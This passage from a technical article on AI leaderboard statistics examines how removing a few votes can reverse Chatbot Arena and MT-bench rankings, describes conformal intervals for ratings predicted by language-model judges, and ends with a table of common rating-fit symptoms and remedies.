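| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview against much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

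Even a well-supported lead can depend on a small share of the votes in a large dataset, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. For a model with N votes against evenly matched opponents, removing one loss raises its rating by about 347/N points, while its standard error is 347/√N. Removing √N carefully chosen losses therefore moves the rating by one standard error. Those losses are 1% of the votes for a model with 10,000 votes and 0.1% for a model with a million. If two votes can reverse a lead, the models were almost exactly level, and a rank interval would already have left their order unresolved.

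Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also has only six models, and the researchers found that wider rating gaps are harder to reverse. The tennis result is almost as robust by percentage, with only 278 matches.

The method is most useful for finding votes worth reading. In some cases, a model was the only one in first place according to bootstrap intervals but lost that status after a few votes were removed, so a verdict that only just passes its threshold deserves the same check. In a system that links categories, the votes that most influence a mathematics verdict may come from coding. Refitting without each of the other categories in turn would show whether the verdict depends on evidence from them.

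### Conformal intervals for predicted ratings

Measured past errors can also supply the error bars. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, used only votes from a language model judge to predict the ratings that human voters would give a model. They tested eight judges on 55 Arena models, holding out one model at a time. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with about 900 appearances per model.

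Counting each judgement as a win, loss or tie mostly put the models in the right order but exaggerated the gaps, because a narrow preference, such as 9 against 8, counted as much as a decisive 8 against 2. The average error was 45.9 Elo points. Kargi and Salinas instead converted the score difference s into a probability of winning, 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), and chose β using human votes that didn't involve the held-out model. For one judge β was 0.60, so a one-point lead counted as a 65% chance of winning and a three-point lead as 86%. The conversion reduced the average error across judges to 17.9 points with little change to the order.

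Fitting β also improved calibration. For the best-calibrated judge, the average difference between predicted and actual win rates was 0.14 with β set to 1, and 0.03 with the fitted value.

They then used split conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from errors on other models. For each of 27 calibration models, they divided the absolute error of the predicted rating by its bootstrap standard error. For a 90% interval, they multiplied a new model's standard error by the 26th smallest ratio. Tested on the other 28 models, the intervals had 92% to 96% coverage, depending on the judge. Typical widths were 74 to 143 points, compared with 132 to 261 when judgements were counted as wins, losses and ties.

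An interval 74 points wide can separate a strong model from a mediocre one but can't rank the leaders. On 22 November 2026, the top 15 models on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were within 33 points of one another. The coverage guarantee also assumes that the new model resembles a random draw from the same population as the calibration models, which is doubtful for a flagship stronger than all of them. The guarantee holds on average over models, so it doesn't ensure the same coverage for specialist models.

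An operator could use the same method to correct a linked system's intervals. Hiding each model's mathematics votes in turn gives each model a ratio of actual error to stated standard deviation. The reference ratings from the hidden votes also contain errors, which make the corrected intervals somewhat too wide for the true ratings. With 30 models, a 95% interval would use the largest ratio, so one unusual model could set the width for all the others. A 90% interval would use the 28th smallest ratio and be less sensitive to one model.

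### Common symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rating intervals but wide rank intervals | Many models with similar ratings | Report top-K verdicts; collect votes between close rivals |
| Linked fit predicts no better than one overall rating | Categories differ little, or have too few votes to show it | Merge the categories, or test on more votes |
| Strong favourites win less often than predicted | Prior too weak, or ties treated inconsistently | Strengthen the prior; treat ties the same way in the fit and the test |
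| Good results on random held-out votes, poor results on later ones | Models, voters or prompts changed | Fit recent votes separately; fix the mix of prompts |
| Good coverage overall, but specialists missed | Assumed skill correlation too high, or large deviations treated as too unlikely | Lower the correlation; allow larger category deviations |
| A model's rating depends on its opponents | Preference cycles or uneven matchups | Spread votes over more pairs; reweight common matchups |
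| A few votes reverse a verdict | Near tie, or a few surprising losses | Mark the verdict unresolved; read those votes |
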